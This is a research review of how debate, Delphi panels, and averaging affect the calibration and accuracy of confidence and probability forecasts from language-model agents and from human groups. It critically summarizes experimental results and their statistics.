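The best-known result on stated confidence in debate comes from models competing to win, rather than working together to find an answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models of early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assigned each model to propose or oppose the motion. Both sides wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then wrote a rebuttal and a closing speech with access to all the earlier rounds. After each speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the experiment with each model debating a copy of itself.

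| Average bet on winning | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, each able to see the other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Each of the 60 debates had two debaters and exactly one winner, so calibrated bets must average 50%, however unequal the models or the motions. The closing bets averaged 33 points higher. This comparison doesn't require knowing who won, which matters because the six AI judges agreed unanimously on only 38% of the debates and the verdicts favored the opposing side 72% of the time.

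In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets above 75%, which Prasad and Nguyen call a logical impossibility. That is a slight overstatement for a single debate, because each side bet after writing its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's. The two sides had different information, so both could have had good reason to bet high. But different information can't justify an average bet above 50% across both sides of many debates, since only one side can win each debate.

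A model's bet that it will win a debate also differs from confidence in a factual answer. A model told to defend a motion can treat the motion as false and still expect to win, because the result depends on its skill, its opponent and the judge. In an ordinary multi-agent debate, an agent can switch answers, and its confidence then applies to the new answer.

The experiment also does not show that the opponent's arguments caused the rise. The speech templates required debaters to explain why their side prevails, shortly before they placed their bets, and there was no condition in which a model gave three speeches without reading an opponent's. Arguing repeatedly for one side might have raised the bets by itself. Prompting models to also consider why their opponent could win reduced the rise to 3 points, which supports this explanation. The experiment does show that models betting on their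 own success were overconfident from the start, and that reading the case against them did not lower their bets.

### Confidence in an answer, before and after exchange

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured confidence in verdicts that can be right or wrong. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, prompted to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a passage supported a claim in 1,950 examples from six datasets. Each copy first gave a verdict and a confidence level on its own, then could revise both after reading the first-round arguments.

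Exchange between agents made their confidence slightly more informative. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.535 in the first round, barely better than guessing, and 0.606 in the second. But agents mostly stuck with their first-round confidence. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence, which accounts for about 48% of its variation, and only 0.10 with correctness, which accounts for 1%.

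Calibration was still poor after the exchange. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. Temperature scaling could not fix this because the confidences were in the wrong order.

The gain in AUROC may not be due to debate. Ji did not test agents that revised in private, so the gain might have come from a second look at the passage. The figures also pool datasets on which the panel's accuracy ranged from 51% to 85%. If confidence were simply higher on the easy datasets than on the hard ones, AUROC would rise without helping anyone judge which of two claims from the same dataset is more likely to be correct.

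Elahi and colleagues provide a broader comparison of token probabilities before and after debate, using 30 pairs of open-weight models that exchanged their reasoning once. The table shows Brier scores after temperature scaling, which removes much of the error in scale. The scores are for one agent from each pair, chosen for its performance on separate questions.

| Task | Before debate | After debate | Debate only when the pair disagreed |
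|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.147 |
| Stance detection (VAST) | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.210 |
| Stance detection (EZStance) | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| Hate speech detection (HatEval) | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.242 |
| College-level questions (MMLU) | 0.242 | 0.227 | 0.237 |

Debating every question made the Brier score worse on three tasks and better on two. AUARC, which measures ranking, improved or worsened with the Brier score in every case. Debating only the disagreements improved all five Brier scores, so the harm on the first three tasks must have come mainly from debating questions on which the pair already agreed. On MMLU, however, debating those questions helped. Brier scores also reflect accuracy, so some of these changes may come from the answers rather than the confidence. The baseline is also a single agent, not a pool.

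*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) proposes to compare confidence with correctness on mathematics and factual questions but has not yet done so. Its results so far cover only essay scoring. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a range of scores, and another criticized that argument. A GPT-5 mini judge then rated each agent's reasoning and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence.

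Token probabilities had an average correlation of 0.34 with the judge's ratings for the supporting agent and 0.18 for the critic. They detected serious failures with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.63, respectively. These numbers are somewhat inflated because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the token probabilities and reported the best one for each rating. A companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), found that the first few tokens were often the most informative. For the supporting agent's quality ratings, though, this held on only one of the two essay sets. On the other, the median over the whole response was more informative.

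The critic's token probabilities were also about 0.05 lower through the middle of its responses. A critic can choose among many possible objections, which makes each next word harder to predict, so the lower probabilities need not indicate doubt. Anyone who compares token probabilities between agents with different roles could mistake an effect of the role for uncertainty.

### Agreement, challenge and persuasion

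If a peer's accuracy is known and its errors are independent, Bayes' rule determines how far an agent's confidence should move when the peer agrees or disagrees. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of one of two options, and a peer that is right 70% of the time picks the other. The agent's odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. If the peer agrees, the probability should rise to 90%.

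Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then read an answer attributed to a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The prompt included Gemma's first answer in some trials but not in others. The table gives Gemma's final confidence in its first choice, measured by token probability, minus the confidence that Bayes' rule would give.

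| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When its first answer was hidden, the model overreacted to disagreement, lowering its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. In the example above, its confidence would fall from 80% to 37% and it would switch answers. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence, even when the prompt contained no advice. GPT-4o showed both biases too.

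Most debate prompts show agents their earlier answers, as in the last column, where confidence was too high in every row. If the agents were copies of one model, their confidence after agreeing would be even further off, because agreement from a peer with the same misconceptions is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. However, the advice in this experiment was only an answer, while real debaters also give reasons.

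A peer's reasons can make calibration worse if they are meant only to persuade. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small models factual questions and then sent messages designed to talk them out of their answers. Averaged over the models and three datasets, the expected calibration error of stated confidence rose from 0.30 to 0.40, and that of token probabilities rose from 0.17 to 0.28. In closer tests, Llama-3.1-8B changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and its confidence stayed high. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence increased, it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

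Two reasoning models that were trying to find the right answer did much better in *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025). Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on cause and effect and debated when they disagreed. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84% to 89% and DeepSeek's from 78% to 87%. Before debating, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Afterwards, their confidence increased when they agreed and often increased when one persuaded the other. A model that rejected its peer's criticism became no less confident. The prompt told the first speaker to be self-confident, which may have exaggerated this pattern.

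Some of that increase was justified, because accuracy improved and agreement between two different models is evidence that their answer is correct. Across these experiments, models seldom became less confident in their final answer, so the effect of exchange on calibration depended mostly on whether accuracy rose along with confidence. Accuracy rose in *CRAwDAD* and fell under deliberate persuasion.

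The studies conflict more directly on discrimination. Ji found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better after an exchange, while in *The Cost of Consensus* the confidence gap between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after private revision. The different baselines and models may explain part of this conflict, since Ji used a much stronger model than the small ones in the other study.

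## Probability forecasts with and without discussion among models

Forecasts of future events avoid several problems that complicate the results above. Each agent gives a probability for the same event, so the probability still refers to that event after the agent changes its mind. What happens determines the correct answer, which removes most grading errors. Every method also forecasts the same events, so any difference in Brier score must come from reliability or resolution.

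The main danger is leakage, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides into two forms. A model may receive information that appeared after the forecast date, or its training data may already contain the outcome. Most of the studies below limit the second risk by using events that happened after the models' training cutoff.

### What agreement does to an average

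Agreement always raises a vote share, but it does not necessarily change an average of probabilities. If three agents assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to an event, and discussion brings them all to 0.6, the average stays at 0.6.

For forecasts pᵢ with average p̄, and an outcome y of 1 or 0:

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the agents' average Brier score. On the right, the first term is the Brier score of the pooled forecast and the second is the spread among the agents' forecasts. If the event in the example happens, the equation becomes 0.167 = 0.160 + 0.007.

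Averaging the agents' forecasts removes the spread among them without any discussion. If forecasts that average 0.6 all converge on 0.6 during debate, the agents' individual scores improve on average, but the pooled forecast stays the same. A study that compared only individual agents before and after debate would show a gain that averaging alone provides. Discussion can change the calibration of an averaged forecast only by moving the average.

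### Three models and one exchange

Schneider and Schramm (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Panels of three agents first made separate forecasts. Each agent then read the other two agents' forecasts and reasoning and gave an updated forecast, under instructions not to feel obliged to change. The panel's forecast was the median of the three, both before and after the exchange.

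Some panels combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. The agents also received background information that Gemini had extracted from Metaculus comments and divided into three parts. In the shared condition, every agent saw all three parts, and in the split condition, each agent saw a different one. For a question on whether weekly US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000, one part gave recent claims figures, another described layoffs and hiring across the economy, and the third listed the states and companies most affected.

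The main measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For example, a forecast that gives a 1% chance to an event that happens scores 4.6.

| Panel and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value | Change in Brier score |
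|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Different models, split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | −0.008 |
| Same model, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | +0.007 |
| Same model, split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | +0.001 |

Discussion improved the mixed panels' forecasts by about 4% but did not improve those of the same-model panels. This fits the earlier argument that copies of one model have little new information to share.

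The evidence for the mixed panels' gain is weaker than p = 0.017 suggests. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without correcting for their number. A Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and neither the log loss result nor the corresponding Brier result (p = 0.014) meets it. The study was also small for effects of this size. Schneider and Schramm calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a true change in the mixed panels with shared information only if that change was at least 0.023. Significant results from studies with so little power tend to overstate the effect.

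The lack of a gain for same-model panels is also uncertain. With shared information, the 95% range runs from a gain of 0.007 to a worsening of 0.047, so a gain as large as the mixed panels' estimated 0.020 is unlikely. With split information, the range runs from a gain of 0.035 to a worsening of 0.051, so a gain of that size remains plausible. The paper mentions 606 same-model panels per condition, but its test statistics match 202. Most of the average worsening came from the Gemini panels, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions. Claude Sonnet panels improved slightly, and GPT-5 panels barely changed. Each model's panels answered a different third of the questions, so these differences may reflect the questions as much as the models.

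The difference between mixed and same-model panels matters more here than either result alone. With shared information, their changes differ by 0.040 (standard error about 0.016, treating the two sets of changes as independent). The evidence that mixing models makes exchange more useful is therefore about as strong as the evidence that exchange helped the mixed panels at all.

Before any discussion, the mixed panels' log loss was lower than the same-model panels' by 0.024 with shared information and by 0.042 with split information. Using different models therefore improved log loss at least as much as discussion did.

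Debate also used more computation than the independent median, with six responses instead of three. An independent pool of six forecasts might have produced some of the same gain. The comparison also had no condition in which models revised their forecasts without seeing the others', though the same-model panels are a rough substitute. Those panels also took a second look at each question and did not improve, so a second look is less likely to explain the mixed panels' gain.

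The split condition failed to show whether discussion can combine different pieces of evidence, because the background information was nearly useless. The first forecasts of agents given one part or all three were not significantly better than those of agents given none.

Schneider and Schramm plotted forecast probabilities against observed frequencies before and after the exchange and saw no consistent change in calibration. The largest departure was among same-model panels with shared information, whose forecasts near 80% were far from the observed frequency after the exchange. But 202 questions spread evenly over ten probability ranges leave about 20 in each, and the observed frequency for 20 forecasts of 80% has a standard error of 9 points. Such plots could therefore show a large loss of calibration but not a modest one.

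### Five ways to coordinate one model

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) splits the Brier score into its parts for five procedures that all used Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from 100 Polymarket markets that closed after the model's training data ended. On Polymarket, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

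In the independent procedure, three agents made separate forecasts, which were then pooled. In debate, three agents read one another's forecasts and revised their own over two rounds. In the consensus procedure, three agents revised their forecasts until they were within 5 points of one another, for up to three rounds. A pipeline passed each question from a researcher to an analyst to a forecaster. In the last procedure, a planner divided the work among specialists and merged their results.

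| Procedure | Brier score | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 |
| Independent | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 |
| Planner and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 |

Debate had a Brier score 0.011 higher than independent forecasting and used 2.3 times as many tokens. Its reliability term was the same, so the whole difference came from lower resolution. Taken at face value, these results show that debate made forecasts worse in a way that recalibration cannot fix. Consensus had the lowest resolution of the five methods and the largest reliability error.

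Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted before the experiment that debate would reduce resolution and improve reliability. The difference in resolution was in the predicted direction, but reliability was no better than in the independent procedure.

The numbers are too noisy to establish either result. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the squared gap between forecast and observed frequency in a group of nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ averages pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ by chance. With ten equally wide groups and 100 questions, this gives an expected reliability term of about 0.017. Debate and independent forecasting both scored 0.020, barely above that, so the data could not reveal a moderate difference in calibration.

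No pair of procedures differed significantly in Brier score. The three smallest p-values, between 0.075 and 0.082, all came from comparisons with consensus and were well above the threshold of 0.005, which corrects for ten comparisons. In a second test, which repeatedly resampled the questions, the same three differences were barely significant at the 95% level and not significant at the 99% level. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm consensus's disadvantage and roughly 2,000 to confirm the small difference observed between independent forecasting and debate.

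A few questions had a large influence on the results. One market was on whether crude oil would hit a low of $100 in April, which it did. The independent agents' forecast was 0.58, while debate produced 0.12 and consensus 0.15. Debate's squared error on this question was 0.60 higher than that of independent forecasting, which adds 0.006 to its average over 100 questions, more than half of its total deficit. Consensus also gave a probability of 0.35 to an actress receiving an award nomination, which she did, while the other four procedures gave between 0.83 and 0.87. The oil and award markets together account for about two fifths of consensus's deficit against independent forecasting. Each procedure ran only once per question, so a bad forecast might not recur.

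Something besides the exchange of forecasts may have lowered the consensus procedure's score. The procedure used about as many tokens as independent forecasting, even though its agents could exchange forecasts for up to three rounds, so either most panels stopped after the first round or their responses were much shorter.

The agents could also see each market's price and price history but could not search the web. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.152, better than any of the five procedures. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether agents could adjust a good existing forecast without making it worse. This may explain why the agents were well calibrated and why the procedures differed so little.

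### When revision moves every forecast the same way

In one study of medical risk estimates, discussion among models shifted the average estimate. Yesil (2026), in *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk*, summarizes a September 2026 medRxiv preprint in which specialist agents reviewed and revised one another's estimates of patients' risk of dying in intensive care. The study compared this process with a fixed vote without revision, using 1,607 cases from each of two hospital datasets.

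Revision raised the average predicted risk of death by 8.1 percentage points in one dataset and 5.4 in the other. Of the 761 cases where the prediction switched between survival and death, 757 switched to death. The revised estimates were not clearly better at ranking patients by risk, as measured by AUROC. The agents also cited more supporting evidence after revision and acknowledged contrary evidence less often, by 22 and 7 points.

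Yesil's title calls this overestimation, but a rise in the estimates does not prove it. If the fixed vote had put the risk too low, the increase would have improved calibration. Checking this requires comparing the average estimate with the actual death rate, which Yesil does not report. Any damage would mostly be to the scale of the estimates, since their ranking hardly changed, and a hospital with records of past outcomes could correct much of it.

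### Averaging forecasts and investigating disagreements

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that shows the value of averaging alone. Ten agents search the news separately and each forecast the same event, then a supervisor agent combines their forecasts. Alur and colleagues tested several ways of combining the forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark.

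| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| One randomly chosen forecast | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches for evidence on disagreements | 0.1125 |

In another test in the same report, a single forecast scored 0.1199. By the formula above, the drop from 0.1182 to 0.1140 equals the average squared spread among the ten forecasts. A typical forecast therefore lay about 6.5 percentage points from the mean of its group, although all ten agents used the same system on the same question. In a separate test on a larger set of market questions, most of the gain came from the first five forecasts.

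A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and their reasoning did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues found from the supervisor's own reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers. In this case, adding a round of discussion by a single reader lost part of the gain from averaging.

The supervisor that beat the mean first listed the points on which the ten agents disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened in the past. It then searched for evidence on those points, revised the forecast, and rated its confidence that the revision was in the right direction. The system used the revision only when that confidence was high and kept the mean otherwise. On 3.8% of questions, the result was more accurate than any of the ten original forecasts, compared with 0.6% for the supervisor that did not search.

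This design protects the pooled forecast in two ways that ordinary debate does not. It adds new evidence after the agents make their first forecasts, and it keeps the independent mean as the default, so weak arguments cannot move it. But its advantage over the mean was only 0.0015, about a third of what averaging gained over a single forecast. Every supervisor that searched looked for disagreements first, so the benefit may come from the additional searching alone.

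Search had a far larger effect than any method of combining forecasts. On 64 live markets that closed during the study, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%.

The averaged forecasts were also too cautious. Extremizing the mean of ten forecasts with a fixed factor of √3 lowered its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain four times as large as the supervisor's. A correction fitted on an older set of questions gave a score of 0.1104, so the right adjustment depended on the questions. Extremizing is more justified here than for repeated runs on identical information, because each agent had done its own research.

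For panels of different models, fitted weights can improve on the plain average. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one without discussion. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, in 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. In each group, they identified the most accurate model and formed pairs from the others, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the rest.

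At least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. That overstates what a user could achieve, because Peng and colleagues picked the best pairs after seeing the test results, from an average of 70 candidates per group. With fitted weights, 28% of all pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with a plain average. Pairs with fitted weights did at least as well as both of their members 96% of the time, compared with 66% for plain averages. Adding a third model helped in one more group, and adding a fourth and fifth brought no further gain.

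Calibration improved more often than accuracy. With fitted weights, 69% of the pairs had an ECE at least as low as the best model in their group. Some of this improvement is recalibration, because the two weights did not have to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.45 and 0.45 average the two forecasts and lower the result by 10%. The random split could also put closely related parts of one question in both halves of the data, which would make the fitted weights look better than they are.

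A weighted pool is a harder baseline for debate to beat than a median or a plain average. A mixed panel's gain from discussion might come from weaker models moving their forecasts toward those of stronger ones, and fitted weights can achieve a similar effect without discussion by giving the stronger models more weight. Schneider and Schramm compared discussion only with the median, so their result does not rule this out.

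### Delphi panels made of models

In the Delphi method, experts revise their answers after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's responses. The method suits language models because a panel of them takes minutes to run instead of months. Two studies report good calibration for such panels, but neither shows that the feedback caused it.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To test calibration, they hid the success rate of one AI agent on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the results of the other agents. Across five models and three benchmarks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.5 percentage points.

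Those estimates came from a single round without feedback, averaged over the five personas, so they are evidence about independent pooling. On two of the benchmarks, each success rate was based on only 40 tasks, and chance could explain every model's calibration error. The third benchmark had 1,507 tasks, enough to show that all five models had a small but real calibration error. The panelists' own ranges were less reliable than their averaged estimates and contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

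Lorenz and Fritz used feedback when they repeated three studies of human experts, but those studies concerned quantities with no known true value, such as the success of future ransomware attacks. The results can therefore show how feedback changed the estimates, but not whether it improved their calibration.

The feedback removed most of the disagreement within a panel. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. Panels running on different models never saw each other's answers, and the difference between them hardly changed, from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers might mistake their near-perfect agreement for precision, although another model's panel gave answers several points away. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the first-round spread and by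 disagreement between models.

Feedback also led one persona to abandon a correct minority view. One question was about the average ransom. According to its briefing, victims pay 30% of the time, and the average payment is $550,000. The intended answer was the amount when victims pay, but four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After receiving a summary with a mean of $254,000 and a mention of one notably higher estimate, it lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one persona with the intended reading kept its answer and identified the source of the confusion. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona in both panels read it correctly from the start.

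The other study, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. These arguments often depend on judgments about the future, and the study used a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in 40 expert roles to put probabilities on those judgments. After each round, the agents saw a summary and one another's responses. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the forecasts fell below 10 points.

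On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, Barrett and colleagues found the panel better calibrated than the Metaculus community, even though the community's forecasts were more recent. The panel's forecasts were also less extreme, which can improve calibration while reducing resolution, so the result does not show that the panel forecast better. Barrett and colleagues did not compare the panel's forecasts with the same 50 agents' first answers. The final forecast was partly a pool of early answers, because it averaged over all rounds and gave more weight to agents whose forecasts changed least between rounds. The good calibration might therefore have come from the agents that the feedback influenced least.

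Forecasts were more often wrong on questions where the agents disagreed more, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The panel then estimated how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold. For example, it put the chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring at 71%. The standard deviations of these estimates were 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues took as a sign of consistency. But a procedure that repeats feedback until the standard deviation drops below 10 points will usually end with a small spread, whether or not the estimates are right.

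## Delphi, nominal groups and averaging in human judgment

Since the 1960s, researchers have compared pooling people's separate judgments with letting them discuss the question. Most of these experiments measured how close a group's answers came to the truth, and only a few measured calibration. The experiments are relevant to debate among models because the procedures are similar and because the results suggest when discussion should improve on averaging.

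### The procedures

In plain averaging, each person makes an estimate alone, and the group's answer is the mean or median. The members need never meet.

In free discussion, people talk face to face without rules and agree on one answer. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, list the usual complaints: groups hurry to a decision, they follow a single line of thought, less confident or junior members keep their doubts to themselves, and dominant personalities have too much influence.

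Delphi replaces the meeting with "controlled opinion feedback", as Dalkey and Helmer (1963) call it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator summarizes the answers, usually as a median and range, sometimes with reasons, and sends the summary back without names. The experts then revise their estimates, and the cycle can repeat. The group's answer is the mean or median of the last round.

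The RAND Corporation first used the Delphi method in 1951 to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output to a given level. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed the range to 167 to 360. The experts had moved closer to agreement, but nobody could check whether their estimates had become more accurate.

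Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed the nominal group technique around 1971. Members sit in the same room and silently write down their estimates. Each then presents an estimate to the group. Once everyone has spoken, a leader runs a discussion to clarify and evaluate the estimates, keeping it on topic and preventing anyone from dominating. Finally, members make new estimates in private, and the group's answer is the average of these. Members talk to one another and know who holds which view, unlike in Delphi, but they never have to reach agreement as they would in free discussion.

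The usual debate among language models follows nearly the same steps as a nominal group. The agents answer privately, exchange reasons and revise their answers privately, and then the final answers are counted. Like Delphi, the debate takes place in writing and normally gives no agent a higher rank than the others.

### Comparisons of accuracy

Early experiments gave conflicting results about which procedure was best. In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues asked groups of four to judge how much more likely a person of a given height was to be male than female. Some groups only averaged their judgments, while others first used Delphi, the nominal group technique or a discussion followed by private estimates. Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978) reports that the nominal groups came closest to the true odds and the Delphi groups were furthest away.

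The size of that difference depends on the scale. On one item, the true odds were 1.8 to 1, nominal groups averaged about 9.6 to 1, and Delphi groups averaged about 19 to 1. In odds, the Delphi groups were more than twice as far off. In probabilities, the true value was 64%, compared with 91% for nominal groups and 95% for Delphi groups, so both were badly overconfident and the choice of procedure made little difference.

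Fischer's *When Oracles Fail* (1981) compared averaging, Delphi, the nominal group technique and discussion to consensus on probability forecasts. Fischer concluded that combining several people's forecasts improves substantially on relying on one expert, but found no evidence that the method of combining them makes much practical difference. Seaver describes what appears to be the same experiment, reported in 1975. Groups saw students' sex, school grades and test scores, and gave probabilities for four ranges of first-year university grades. There was virtually no difference among the procedures under a logarithmic scoring rule.

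The strongest numerical evidence for Delphi comes from a literature review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999). Delphi beat statistical averaging in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary interacting groups, it won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

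If Delphi and averaging were equally good, a split at least as uneven as twelve to two would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so the count is fairly good evidence that Delphi has some advantage. The count doesn't measure the size of the advantage, and studies that found no difference may be less likely to be published. The evidence against interacting groups is much weaker. Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that hadn't measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left a count of three to one with two ties, a result that could easily happen by chance.

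Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original method in ways that make its results hard to generalize. Researchers often test students on almanac questions, whereas RAND designed the method for experts. The kind of question can matter. In 1975, Klaus Brockhoff gave bankers both almanac questions and forecasts in their own field. Delphi groups tended to have smaller errors than face-to-face groups on the almanac questions but larger errors on the forecasts.

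Graefe and Armstrong tested 227 students in 44 groups, with eleven groups using each of four procedures. The groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given the share in 1900. The fourth procedure was a prediction market. Members traded contracts that paid more the higher the true percentage was, and the last price was the group's estimate. The errors and gains below are in percentage points.

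| Procedure | Mean error | Gain over members' first estimates | Gain over the average of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Free discussion | 7.21 | – | – |

The differences among the four procedures were not statistically significant. The last two columns show that averaging accounts for roughly 85% of Delphi's improvement over an individual and 87% of the nominal groups'.

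Delphi's remaining gain of 0.54 points was significant in a one-tailed test, but part of it may not come from the exchange. Graefe and Armstrong combined first estimates with the mean and revised ones with the median, which is less sensitive to wild guesses. The gains also depend heavily on a question about motor vehicle production. Without it, the nominal groups do about 0.5 points worse than the average of their own first estimates, and Delphi's gain falls to 0.2 points.

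### Pooled probabilities before and after interaction

Seaver ran the comparison closest to the question of debate and calibration. Groups of four, mostly graduate students who knew one another, answered a different set of questions under each of five conditions: no interaction, Delphi, spoken reasons without discussion, the nominal group technique, and discussion to consensus. Every member gave probabilities before and after the interaction, so each group's first answers served as its own independent pool.

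One task had 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The table shows Seaver's quadratic scores converted to Brier scores, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| | Equal-weight average of the group | Individual members |
|---|---|---|
| Before interaction | 0.219 | 0.253 |
| After Delphi | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| After spoken reasons | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| After nominal group discussion | 0.201 | 0.222 |
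| After consensus discussion | 0.214 | 0.225 |

Individuals' probabilities initially scored slightly worse than a coin toss and improved under every kind of interaction. The averaged probabilities were better than a coin toss from the start and changed little. Nominal groups had the best scores, but neither the differences between types of interaction nor the changes from before to after were statistically significant. When groups had to agree on a single probability, it scored 0.222, no better than the average of their members' probabilities before discussion.

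Before interaction, the simple averages were quite well calibrated, but afterwards the pooled probabilities were more extreme and less well calibrated. Since the pooled Brier scores hardly changed, Murphy's decomposition suggests that the groups gained about as much resolution as they lost in reliability. If so, recalibration could have made discussion a net benefit on these questions, but Seaver did not test this.

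On the other task, members gave a full probability distribution for a percentage, and interaction made the averaged distributions significantly worse. The true value should fall in the middle half of a well-calibrated distribution 50% of the time. For equal-weight averages, it did so 52% of the time before interaction and 34% afterwards. It should fall in the outermost 2% only 2% of the time, but it did so 5% of the time before interaction and 16% afterwards.

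These distributions became too narrow mainly because the members' estimates moved closer together. The width of an averaged distribution reflects both each member's uncertainty and the disagreement among members. The middle half of an individual's distribution narrowed only from 14.0 to 11.5 percentage points, while that of the group average narrowed from 26.6 to 15.7. The members were overconfident even before they interacted, but their disagreement kept the pool's uncertainty realistic until interaction removed much of that disagreement.

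### What lets interaction beat an average

Interaction can help most when members have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's MRI scan, the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Any average of their estimates is 0.9, which is too cautious for the same reason as in the earlier example with two forecasters who had separate clues.

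Seaver's groups had little such information to combine. When Seaver pooled their first answers by adding weighted log-odds, a total weight of 1.0, the lowest tried, worked best, which amounts to treating four people's opinions as one person's worth of evidence. So almanac questions given to similar students are a poor test of what interaction can do.

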